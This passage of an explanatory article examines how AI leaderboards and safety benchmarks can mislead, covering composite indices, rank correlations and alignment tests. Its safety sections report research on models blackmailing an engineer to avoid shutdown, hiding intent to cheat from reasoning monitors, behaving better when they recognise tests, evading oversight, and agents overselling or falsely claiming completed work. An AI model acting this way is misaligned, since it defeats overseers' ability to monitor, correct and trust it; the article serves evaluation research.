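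Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because its questions were carefully written and its annotators were experts. Another likely reason is that its votes cover only six models of very unequal strength, since the team's analysis links fragile rankings to small gaps between scores. The result does not show that 80 questions would give a stable ranking of today's leading models.

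To reduce the noise, the paper recommends asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and having someone review the votes.

### Indices that combine many tests

Combining several tests gives a broader picture than any one of them, but someone has to decide how much each test counts, and there is no single correct choice. Suppose model A scores 80 in programming and 50 in reading, and model B scores 70 and 62. With equal weights, B leads by 66 to 65. If programming counts for 60%, A leads by 68 to 66.8.

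The best-known index of this kind is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Version 4.3, from September 2026, combined ten tests, each weighted between 5% and 15%.

The weights show where a model's points come from. Artificial Analysis reported on 9 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the questions it couldn't answer correctly, Astra guessed on 51% instead of admitting that it didn't know, compared with 92% for Sol. This drop in the hallucination rate, which has a weight of 5%, was worth about two points. Astra also scored 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line, and this added another 1.9. About four of the six points came from these two tests.

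Ratings have no natural maximum, so anyone combining them with other scores must also choose how to scale them. One component, AA-Briefcase, has judge models compare the files that AI agents produce in simulated office projects, which gives a rating like Arena's. According to the company's description of its current method, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to get a share between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points becomes 5 points on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the lead's effect on the index.

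### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. MT-Bench was nearly saturated from the start, because GPT-4 already scored near the top of the scale.

Near the top of the scale, a few very hard questions and the test's own mistakes decide the order. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents. It also gave programs in SciCode, a scientific programming test, 300 seconds to run instead of 60, because the grader had been failing code that was slow but correct. If the best models miss only five questions in a hundred, a few such errors can determine which ranks first.

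The remedy is to replace easy tests with harder ones, but old and new scores then can't be compared. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The top three models scored 50, 49 and 48. In June, version 4.1 added harder tasks that the company said would "better separate frontier models". It also dropped IFBench, the index's dedicated test of instruction-following, although the company still runs it on new models.

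### September 2026

The index then changed twice in about a week, while the company was publishing results for the newly released GPT-6 Astra, whose main rival was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Version | Main changes | Top of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, 6 August | Newer judge models | Claude Opus 5 first with 63 |
| 4.2, 4 September | GPQA Diamond, a science test, out; AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, in | Claude Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra second |
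| 4.3, by 9 September | Harder Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, replaces a banking test | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra level with 53; Claude Opus 5 has 51 |

Claude Opus 5's score fell 12 points between August and September, although only the tests had changed. GPT-6 Astra moved from second place to a tie for first in five days.

The revision that produced the tie affected only 15% of the index. Astra had the highest score on AutomationBench-AA, and on the new Terminal-Bench it scored 59.1% to Fable's 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index. That lead comes to fewer than five of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, so some of the change in ranking could be noise. Astra's score on GDP.pdf, which stayed in the index, also fell from 33.2% on 4 September to 31% on 9 September, probably because the company had changed how it handled large images.

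The two models also differ despite their tied score of 53. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, and Astra did better on the two new tests. Someone who wants to automate office workflows would learn more from the AutomationBench-AA score than from the tied overall score.

Artificial Analysis gave reasonable reasons for the revisions. On 4 September it said that models had saturated GPQA Diamond, and that it wanted more realistic tasks and more private tests, which are harder to game. It had held back changes during recent major launches to keep the index stable, but decided that the pace of progress called for an immediate update. In announcing version 4.3, the company said it had brought forward changes already planned for version 5.

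The timing raises a doubt because the company runs the tests itself, so it could see how a revision would affect the leaders before announcing it. Several sets of tests would have been defensible, and whoever chooses among them after seeing the scores can influence who comes first, as a developer can by choosing among private variants. There is no sign that the company did this. It kept GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Astra did worse than its predecessor, at 10% of the index until October. But a reader who saw only the 9 September headline, that Astra "ties leadership", could not have known that a different set of tests had put it second the week before.

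Artificial Analysis kept revising the index and lists four versions that began in September alone. The last two changed the judge models and the way it calculates ratings. Version 5.0 followed in October and dropped SciCode, on which Fable had beaten Astra, and GDPval-AA. A claim that a model ranks first on this index therefore needs to include the version number as well as the date.

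## Can benchmarks of safety and honesty mislead in the same way?

A model can top any of the rankings described so far and still be unsafe or dishonest. Xwin-LM beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but wrote toxic text about twenty times as often. Developers and outside groups therefore publish separate scores for alignment in the stricter sense, which is whether a model behaves as its makers intend, honestly and without harm.

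Safety and honesty are harder to score than skill. A correct solution on a maths test proves that a model can solve the problem, but a safety test has to show what the model will do when it could gain from misbehaving. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes evaluations of this kind as still at an early stage.

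### What the scores count

| Kind of test | What happens | What the score usually counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The model gets requests for dangerous help, some of them reworded to get past its refusals | Share of requests it helps with |
| Staged dilemmas | An AI agent gets a goal that it can reach most easily by doing something wrong | Share of scenarios in which it does wrong |
| Audits by another model | One model plays the user, often over many turns, and a judge model grades the conversation | Share of conversations that pass |
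| Logs of real sessions | A judge model reads what agents did for real users | Share of sessions with a failure |

A null model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests that counts only refusals. Careful builders therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count refusing them as an error.

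The results of staged dilemmas depend heavily on which severity the builder counts as misaligned. *ODCV-Bench* puts agents into 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethics, the law or safety. It scores the severity of each agent's behaviour from 0 to 5, and the misalignment rate is the share of scenarios that score 3 or more. An agent that scores 0 in 30 scenarios and 5 in the other ten has a misalignment rate of 25% and an average severity of 1.25. An agent that scores 2 in every scenario has a rate of 0% and an average of 2. The first agent is safer by average severity and the second by misalignment rate. *ODCV-Bench* reports both measures. With only 40 scenarios, a rate of 25% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

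*ODCV-Bench* runs its scenarios in two versions, one that explicitly instructs the agent to hit the target and one that only puts it under pressure from the target. The benchmark calls an agent "Obediently Misaligned" if it cheats mainly when instructed, and uses "Proactive Deception" for cheating that is more frequent without instructions. A single cheating rate for both versions would hide this difference.

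Audits cover a wider range of behaviours. The *Alignment Leaderboard* tests 37, in six categories that include honesty, safety and robustness. Its honesty checks include whether a model admits uncertainty and accepts correction gracefully. A judge model gives scores from 1 to 5, which the leaderboard converts into a pass rate. The weaknesses of judge models apply here too, since a judge biased against an angry tone may mark down an honest answer. The model playing the user can also start answering like an assistant, which makes the conversation invalid as a test.

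Some organisations combine several such tests into one ranking. The Risk Index on the Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the tests include resistance to attempts to get round a model's safeguards, overconfidence on exam questions, and willingness to give false answers under pressure. The average gives each test equal weight. Someone who wants an agent to handle company email should care far more about the first of these than about exam questions, and can see how a model did on it only by looking at the separate scores.

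### Safety scores that follow ability

Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), examined how much safety benchmarks add to ordinary tests of ability. For dozens of language models, they compared a summary measure of general ability, including knowledge and reasoning, with scores on each safety benchmark. Many of the safety scores rose almost in step with ability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its safety score rise as a by-product, and announce progress on safety. They called this safetywashing.

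TruthfulQA, which Ivison and colleagues had to drop because its questions had leaked, is one of the benchmarks whose scores closely tracked ability. It asks about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned more facts will repeat fewer misconceptions even if it is no more honest. Multiple-choice ethics tests have a similar weakness, because a model that knows which answer people approve of may still act differently when it has a task to finish.

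Machiavelli tests models in text adventure games that give them chances to lie and grab power. More capable models tended to score lower on it, so a developer cannot raise the score just by training a stronger model. That makes the benchmark harder to use for safetywashing.

*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general progress in ability. This definition is useful for judging claims about research but strict for judging models. A model that understands requests better may cause less harm, and its users benefit whatever the reason. A high correlation with ability does mean that a safety score adds little information to a test of ability. The paper's correlations cover models from 2024 and earlier, and may be different today.

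Later tests are designed to separate lying from error more cleanly. MASK, one of the six tests in the Risk Index, first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a company spokesman with bad news to hide. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes hasn't lied. A very knowledgeable model can still fail by saying the opposite of what it knows to be true.

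Lower ability can also improve a model's safety score. The Risk Index includes a set of virology questions whose answers could help someone do harm, and it counts useful answers against the model. A model can therefore score well because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know any virology.

Even a staged dilemma can fail to separate ability from intent. In case studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to work out why models had acted harmfully in simulated workplaces. Some models might have failed to notice the harm, while others might have noticed it and gone ahead. A misalignment rate counts both as the same failure, although the first kind of model needs better judgment and the second needs much closer supervision.

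### Training on the dilemmas in the test

The clearest evidence that developers can train a model to a safety test comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop its models from behaving badly in a set of staged dilemmas it had published the year before. In the best-known one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

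The team used three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. To fix this, the researchers first had Claude write thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, kept the ones in which the model had behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of the training data | Harmful choices in the test |
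|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answered well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, answered with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations giving users ethical advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an assistant refusing a temptation very like those in the test. The good behaviour in those examples had little effect unless they also gave good reasons for it. To get better answers, the team gave Claude a hidden instruction to think about its ethics and be open about its doubts as it wrote, then deleted the instruction before training.

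In the third and fourth rows, the problem appears nearly solved. But the same models did no better on a separate audit, in which another system tested them in a much wider range of situations. This is overfitting, as with IFEval's constraints. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it lowers the score that would have revealed the problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

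The last row shows a different approach, which trains the model on conversations where a user faces a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule. The model only gives advice and uses no tools. This training lowered the test score as much as the largest set of imitation dilemmas did, using one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also had the best overall result on the separate audit.

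The quality of the replies mattered more than the idea itself. Claude rewrote every reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. When the team skipped that step, the rate of harmful choices rose back to 19%.

Other broad training also carried over. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, few of them about anything like blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Behaviour in the dilemmas also improved when ordinary safety training included descriptions of tools that the tasks did not need.

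A released model provides some evidence from outside the laboratory experiments. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the imitation dilemmas, which brought its blackmail rate near zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A buyer who compared the two models by blackmail rate alone would have seen almost no difference.

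Anthropic wrote the dilemmas, the training data and the audit that the advice-trained model passed. The audit covers a finite list of situations, so passing it doesn't show that the model would behave well in all others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. They also ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and can't say how well the methods will work on stronger ones.

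### Misbehaviour that disappears from view

A safety score can also improve because evidence of cheating has disappeared. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating, usually with another model. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a reasoning model learned to hide its intent to cheat. During training on programming tasks, the model had begun cheating, for example by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read its reasoning to catch this. When the team penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed the cheating, it largely stopped stating its intent but kept cheating.

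Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, so the model could either stop cheating or keep cheating but stop writing about it. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement in either case. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning, so that the text remains useful as evidence.

Penalising a model's reasoning is worse for a benchmark than the narrow training in Anthropic's experiment. A broader audit could still find the misbehaviour after training on imitation dilemmas, whereas penalising the reasoning made it harder to find, even for an auditor with completely new questions. A developer that reports falling rates of cheating should therefore say whether the graders looked at the model's actions, its reasoning or both, and whether training put any pressure on the reasoning.

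### Models that recognise a test

If a model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it, its score can understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model realises that 80% of the test scenarios are staged and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in one in ten of the rest. Its misalignment rate on the test is 2%, but in real use, where nothing is staged, it would be 10%.

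Models do recognise tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card, or published safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model wrote in a noticeable minority of audit conversations that it might be in a test. When the company's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, the model behaved somewhat worse in some scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the remarks, since it suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

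The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. The early Opus 4.5 was generally less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to comment on being tested, but both could often tell a test from real use when the testers asked directly. A model may therefore recognise a test without saying so.

Anthropic's researchers had the same problem with their 2026 case studies. In some runs the model showed signs of suspecting a test, so they chose their main examples from runs without such signs. They add that this is far from enough to rule out the model recognizing a test in subtler ways, and that a simulated workplace never perfectly matches a real one.

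Publishing a test makes it easier for later models to recognize. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished their basic training before the blackmail scenario became public, so these models could not have learned about it. Later models have probably been trained on many articles about an AI that blackmails an engineer over an affair. A good result from them on that scenario is weaker evidence of safety, as with any leaked test.

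The wording of a dilemma can also change the result. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI agent in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. A staged dilemma may therefore lead researchers to overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

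Builders of such tests usually don't intend their rates as forecasts. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to know the most worrying things a model might try if it had the chance. It wasn't estimating how often the chance would come up or whether the attempt would succeed. A headline that a model "blackmails people 22% of the time" leaves out that the rate comes from tests that gave the model the chance.

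### Using real conversations instead

Tests can avoid artificial scenarios by starting from real conversations. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply in each, and had five of its newer models write a new one. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The researchers compared the results with rates estimated from at least 200,000 real conversations with each model.

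Real requests give a model little reason to suspect a test, and most safety benchmarks lack a comparison with actual use. But the earlier replies in these conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model might notice this. An OpenAI model also graded other OpenAI models, so all the rates could be too low if the judge favors answers from its own family. People who agreed to have their chats published may not ask the things that cause the most trouble.

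Sample size is a bigger limitation than it seems. If a behaviour has a probability p in each of n conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n conversations reaches 95% when its rate p is about 3/n. With 100,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 has about a 95% chance of turning up. With 300 conversations, a model that does something terrible in one conversation out of 100 has the same chance of being caught. A model can therefore have quite a high failure rate and still show no failures in a short test.

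Evaluating agents requires a different kind of record, because the harm usually comes from what they do to files and systems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a judge model to search logs of programming sessions for two kinds of severe misconduct. In monitor evasion, the agent weakened a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. In overselling, it presented its work as more successful than it was.

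| Source of the logs | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The rates in the two collections differ by a factor of nearly twenty. The same judge and definitions can give a worrying result or a reassuring one, depending on whose sessions the judge scores. Users, tasks and models may all differ between the collections, and the totals don't show which of these differences matter. Comparing one company's published failure rate with another's would be meaningless unless both came from similar users doing similar work.

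### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena also lets visitors hand whole jobs to AI agents, and its method avoids that problem. Arena (2026) explains that the site assigns a model to each session at random. Users with difficult projects are then about equally likely to get any of the models, so a difference in results should come from the models. Arena estimates a model's effect as

average result in sessions with that model − average result across all models.

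If 4% of a model's sessions contained a certain failure and the average over all models was 6%, the effect would be −2 points. (Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions, because the models and the tasks change.)

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. The failures it covers include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

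A separate index was needed because users can't see most of this misconduct. Arena's original agent ranking relies partly on whether users approve or reject the result and whether they praise it or complain. Arena found that agents given requests with several parts usually complete all of them and occasionally leave one unfinished. More rarely, an agent leaves a part unfinished but presents the job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent will click "approve", so successful bluffing raises a score that depends on approval.

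No team of people could easily read 90,000 agent sessions, some with hundreds of commands, so a judge model must do most of the grading. A judge's preference for its own answers probably matters less here than when it compares two essays, because it can search the log for the command that would have run a check. But it is often less clear whether the user had given permission to delete a file.

Ability probably affects the index. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes and has fewer failures to conceal, and a file deleted by accident looks the same in the log as one deleted in defiance of the user. Scores would therefore improve from one generation to the next whether the models had become more capable or better behaved. But the index isn't just a ranking by skill. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models on the index, ranked only 13th in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) six weeks later, and Grok 4.7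 wasn't in the top 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in both.

Training a model for this test is harder than for a fixed set of dilemmas, since visitors bring new tasks every day. In one week that Arena described in June, they started 128,244 sessions, more than the whole index covers. A developer could still train a model to avoid the kinds of failure that Arena counts. Users would benefit if the model learned to ask before deleting anything. But it could instead learn to write "this should now work" rather than "I have tested this", which would remove the false claims from the index without helping users know whether the program works.

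Like any record of sessions, the index can only count what appears in the logs. If an agent says it ran a test when it didn't, the log contradicts the claim, but an agent can also run a test too weak to fail and leave a log that looks fine. Grading more sessions won't reveal this misconduct, because the grader can't see it in any of them. Misconduct also became hidden from the grader when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning.

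The index does best on recognition, because real users' projects don't look like staged dilemmas. But the agents all run in Arena's own software, with its particular tools and instructions, and a model could learn to associate those with being evaluated.

Real work also has few of the temptations that staged dilemmas contain. Hardly any visitor gives an agent both a threat of shutdown and compromising emails about an engineer, so a high place on the index is almost no evidence about whether a model would resort to blackmail. Even ordinary misconduct is hard to measure when it is rare. The 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 for each model, so by the formula above, a model could misbehave in one of every 1,100 sessions on average and still have a 5% chance of a clean record. For a failure that occurs in 2% of sessions, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about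 0.7 percentage points, so rates of 2.0% and 2.5% would be a statistical tie.

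## Does a high rank predict good performance in use?

Leaderboards are good at ruling out weak models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared several automatic benchmarks with Arena's style-corrected ranking of 23 models from April 2025. The seven models that Arena's voters liked least, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tülu 2+DPO 70B, were also the bottom seven on Arena-Hard and on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The rankings agreed on the weakest models even though the benchmarks used fixed requests and a machine judge, while the voters asked whatever they liked.

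The benchmarks are also cheap and quick. A developer can check in an afternoon whether this year's model has overtaken last year's, without recruiting voters.

The usual evidence for such benchmarks is their rank correlation with Arena. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval 2.0, and 0.98 after controlling for response length. They call Arena a "silver standard" because its visitors may judge by surface features. Even if Arena ranked models perfectly, a correlation of 0.98 would be weak evidence that a benchmark orders the top models correctly.

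### What a correlation of 0.98 allows

Spearman's coefficient compares two orderings of the same n models. For each model, take the difference d between its places in the two lists and square it. Then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A benchmark can agree almost perfectly with voters' ranking overall and still put their third choice first. Suppose it ranks 38 models, the number in Dubois and colleagues' comparison, in the same order as voters, except that it reverses the top three. The first and third models are each two places out and the second is in the same place, so the squared differences add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The Spearman rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(38 × 1,443) = 1 − 48/54,834, or about 0.999.

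Larger mistakes cost surprisingly little too.

| The benchmark's only mistake, among 38 models | Sum of d² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| It reverses the top three | 8 | 0.999 |
| It reverses the top five | 40 | 0.996 |
| It puts the best model tenth | 90 | 0.990 |
| It puts the best model 14th | 182 | 0.980 |
| It reverses the whole top ten | 330 | 0.964 |

These cases are invented, and a real benchmark's ranking errors are probably scattered along the list. But the coefficient is the same wherever the errors fall, so a reader can't use it to tell whether the top models are in the right order.

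Adding weak models also raises the coefficient. Reversing the top three in a list of ten models gives 0.952, while the same reversal in a list of 38 gives 0.999. A benchmark builder can therefore get a higher correlation by adding 28 weak models that are easy to tell apart, without ordering the leaders any better.

### Agreement among stronger models

Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, both lower than the benchmarks' developers had reported. Arena-Hard's developers had already found a lower figure for AlpacaEval, 0.919, than AlpacaEval's developers had. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models in their set made the task harder.

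Part of the drop comes from the choice of reference ranking. Against Arena's ordinary ranking, without the style correction, the correlation rises to 0.815 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.936 for Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval's raw win rate, without length control, correlated slightly better with both rankings, at 0.761 for the style-corrected one and 0.839 for the ordinary one.

Even these 23 models range from 10th to 119th place on Arena. The study doesn't report a correlation for the top models alone, but the published scores are enough to calculate one. For the ten models that Arena ranked highest, the correlation is 0.34 for Arena-Hard and 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. With so few models, chance alone could easily produce figures like these. Some drop is also unavoidable, because models of similar quality are harder to rank and Arena's own ranking contains errors. Still, the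 scores provide no good evidence that either benchmark can rank the better models.

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 57.0%, but was ninth of the 23 on Arena. Gemma 2 9B, a small free model, scored 44.9% on AlpacaEval, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 39.2%, although Arena's voters had put the Llama model 22nd and the Gemma model 74th.

Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, AlignEval, tests models as judges instead of grading their answers. It works as follows:

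1. GPT-4o compares answers to Arena-Hard's prompts from 15 models with those of a baseline model, seeing each pair in both orders.
2. The builders discard every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order changed, which removes about half of them.
3. They keep 2,671 pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts as the answer key. A second version uses the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
4. A new model judges the same pairs, and its score is how often it agrees with the key, adjusted for agreement by chance.

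The method assumes that a model that recognises good answers can usually write them. Its rankings had a correlation with Arena's of 0.856 for the GPT-4o version and 0.885 for the Claude version. Scoring another model needs no paid judge, because the answer key already exists. But each version favoured its own model family, with an earlier GPT-4o second in the GPT-4o version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in the Claude version. Liu and colleagues also warn that a developer could raise a model's rank by training it to be a good judge, without improving its answers.

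IFEval only checks things like word limits and commas, yet its loose version had a correlation of 0.919 with Arena, higher than AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or either version of AlignEval. This is probably because stronger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any reasonable test puts a mixed group of models in roughly the right order. The same effect makes many safety scores rise with ability. A high correlation with Arena therefore doesn't show that a benchmark measures what people want from an assistant.

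Liu and colleagues found that averaging a model's ranks on AlpacaEval and IFEval raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.746 to 0.925, and both versions of AlignEval reached 0.946.

### Models that people like and models that know

A ranking based on preferences can also miss qualities that people don't notice when they compare two answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained free models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, which was a popular, cheap way to make a chatbot at the time. Crowd workers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT. On tests with answer keys, however, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in their training data.

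The imitation models reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. A rater can see the style at a glance, but checking the facts takes work. Today's models have far more knowledge, but Arena's fact-checking in 2026 still found only a weak connection between people's preference for an answer and its accuracy.

It also matters whether a model that doesn't know an answer says so or makes one up. Artificial Analysis uses a factual test called AA-Omniscience to measure the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although the model was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. The month before, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

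The number of false answers a user sees depends on both knowledge and guessing:

false answers per 100 questions = (100 − correct answers) × hallucination rate.

Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another gets only 35 right and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 30 false answers and the second about three. A student revising for a quiz might prefer the first model, but a lawyer checking citations would be better off with the second.

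Such a difference barely changes an overall score. The hallucination rate had a 5% weight in Artificial Analysis's September index, so the gap between 59% and 4% was worth 2.75 points, which a model could make up by doing somewhat better on tests of programming or office work.

### Right once, right every time

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question. Someone who uses a model every day also needs to know whether it will keep getting the same kind of question right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

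According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models in three ways:

- The single-try score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on one attempt.
- The ceiling is the share of families that it can solve when it has several attempts and needs to succeed only once.
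- The floor is the share of families that it solves consistently, across both repeated attempts and the different versions.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on the ceiling, but averaged only 85.8% on the floor, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ceiling scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while floor scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Models with similar scores on a benchmark that allows retries can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are in use.

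Even a small error rate matters when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step job without a mistake 54% of the time. On this test, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that required reading images, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on those questions than on text.

The test's failure rates overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test is therefore good for comparing reliability, but poor for estimating how often someone will see a mistake in a normal week. The models are also improving, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant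 progress over six months.

Rank did predict consistency in this case. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%, and it also ranks near the top of general indices. But it guesses on most of the factual questions it can't answer. A user who wants "reliability" has to decide whether that means consistency on simple tasks or acknowledging when it can't answer.

### First overall, second at the job

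Overall rankings can also hide strengths and weaknesses in particular fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject and shows that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. A software company that picked the overall leader would have picked the second-best model for its own work, at least on these benchmarks.

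Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar result on a different test, GDPx. This test, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank the model first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, so someone who works in a town hall learns little from the ranking about how useful the model would be to them.

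People's experience of a model can also differ from its scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra has been mostly negative. According to the post, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. The reactions don't come from a survey, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged part of the problem at the launch, saying there was more work to do on "making the models nice to work with".

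### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried to measure usefulness more directly by giving models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026, when six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

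In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They explain that this doesn't put the models two thirds of the way to doing the job, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones.

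Two of the failures show what a general benchmark can miss. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

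In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the comparison in November with the newest models. None of the six met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index.

The October leaders also ranked near the top of Epoch's index, so the index gave a fair idea of which models would do best. It couldn't show whether the best model was good enough, because a rank only compares models with each other. A manager deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know how the model compares with the person who does it now.

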